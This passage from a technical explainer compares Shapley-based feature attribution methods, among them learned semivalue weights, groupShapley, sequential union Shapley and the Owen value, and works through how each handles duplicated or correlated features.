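The learned weights always score at least as well as the Shapley value on the measure used to select them, so a fairer test is how accurately a model predicts the real outcome from the top-ranked features. Kwon and Zou compared their method with the Shapley value and the largest contribution on four regression and four classification data sets, and reported that their method needed fewer features to reach a given accuracy. On a data set about aircraft wing noise, their method's top ten features gave a squared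 error of 0.53. The Shapley ranking did not reach an error that low with any number of features.

Changing the weights does not remove the problem with copies, because the result is still a semivalue and gives every copy the same score. In the earlier model, five copies jointly supply 1 unit of accuracy and a unique feature adds 0.1. The best order for revealing the features is one copy, then the unique feature, then the other four copies, which then add nothing. No symmetric score can produce this order, because it would have to rank the unique feature below one copy and above the others. An analyst can get this order by recalculating the scores after each choice. The learned weights also depend on the measure of success, and Kwon and Zou acknowledge that there is no agreed measure.

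### Scoring copies as a group

If the analyst knows which features are copies, the simplest solution is to treat them as one player. *groupShapley* (2021) compares this with adding up the members' separate Shapley values and finds no reason to prefer the sum, which takes longer to compute and is not generally a Shapley value of the grouped game. For copies, the sum also has the drawback that it changes with their number. *The Most Important Features in Generalized Additive Models Might Be Groups* (2025) found a similar advantage to grouping in models that add up a separate curve for each feature. As two features became more correlated, their joint importance stayed constant, but at perfect correlation each feature alone received only half of it.

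Merging a group into a single player hides how its members interact. *Sequential Elimination and Union Shapley Value for Group Assessment in Coalitional Games* (Kępczyński and Skibski, 2025) gives an example in which players A and B together produce one unit, and C and D together produce another. As merged players, the pair A and B and the pair A and C both score 1, although removing A and B destroys only one unit and removing A and C destroys both. Kępczyński and Skibski instead remove the members one at a time and add up each member's Shapley value at the moment of its removal. A and B then score 1/2, because B is worth nothing once A has gone, while A and C still score 1.

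This works well for complementary features, but it exaggerates the importance of copies. With two copies, the first to be removed has a Shapley value of 1/2 and the remaining one then has a Shapley value of 1, so the pair scores 3/2 although the outcome is worth only 1. For ten copies the total is $1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1{10}$, or about 2.9. The merged score is 1 in both cases.

The Owen value divides the outcome among groups of features by the Shapley value, then divides each group's share among its members in the same way. In the earlier example of two overlapping variables, copying variable 1 lowered the Shapley value of variable 2. If the two copies are put in one group, the Owen value gives them 0.375 bits each and leaves variable 2 at its original 0.75. With ten copies, each gets 0.075 and their total is still 0.75. The Banzhaf–Owen value also leaves variable 2's score unchanged,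 but the ten copies' total falls to 0.015.

The Owen value keeps symmetry and efficiency, so each copy's score still shrinks as copies are added, but the total for the information stays the same however many columns carry it. This depends on grouping the right features. Zhou, Xiao and Weng (2026), in *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)*, show that common ways of dividing an image into regions produce inconsistent groups, and that better regions improve the explanations. Exact copies are easy to find, but if an analyst leaves one out of the group by mistake, the old problem returns because the Owen value splits the credit between the group and that copy.
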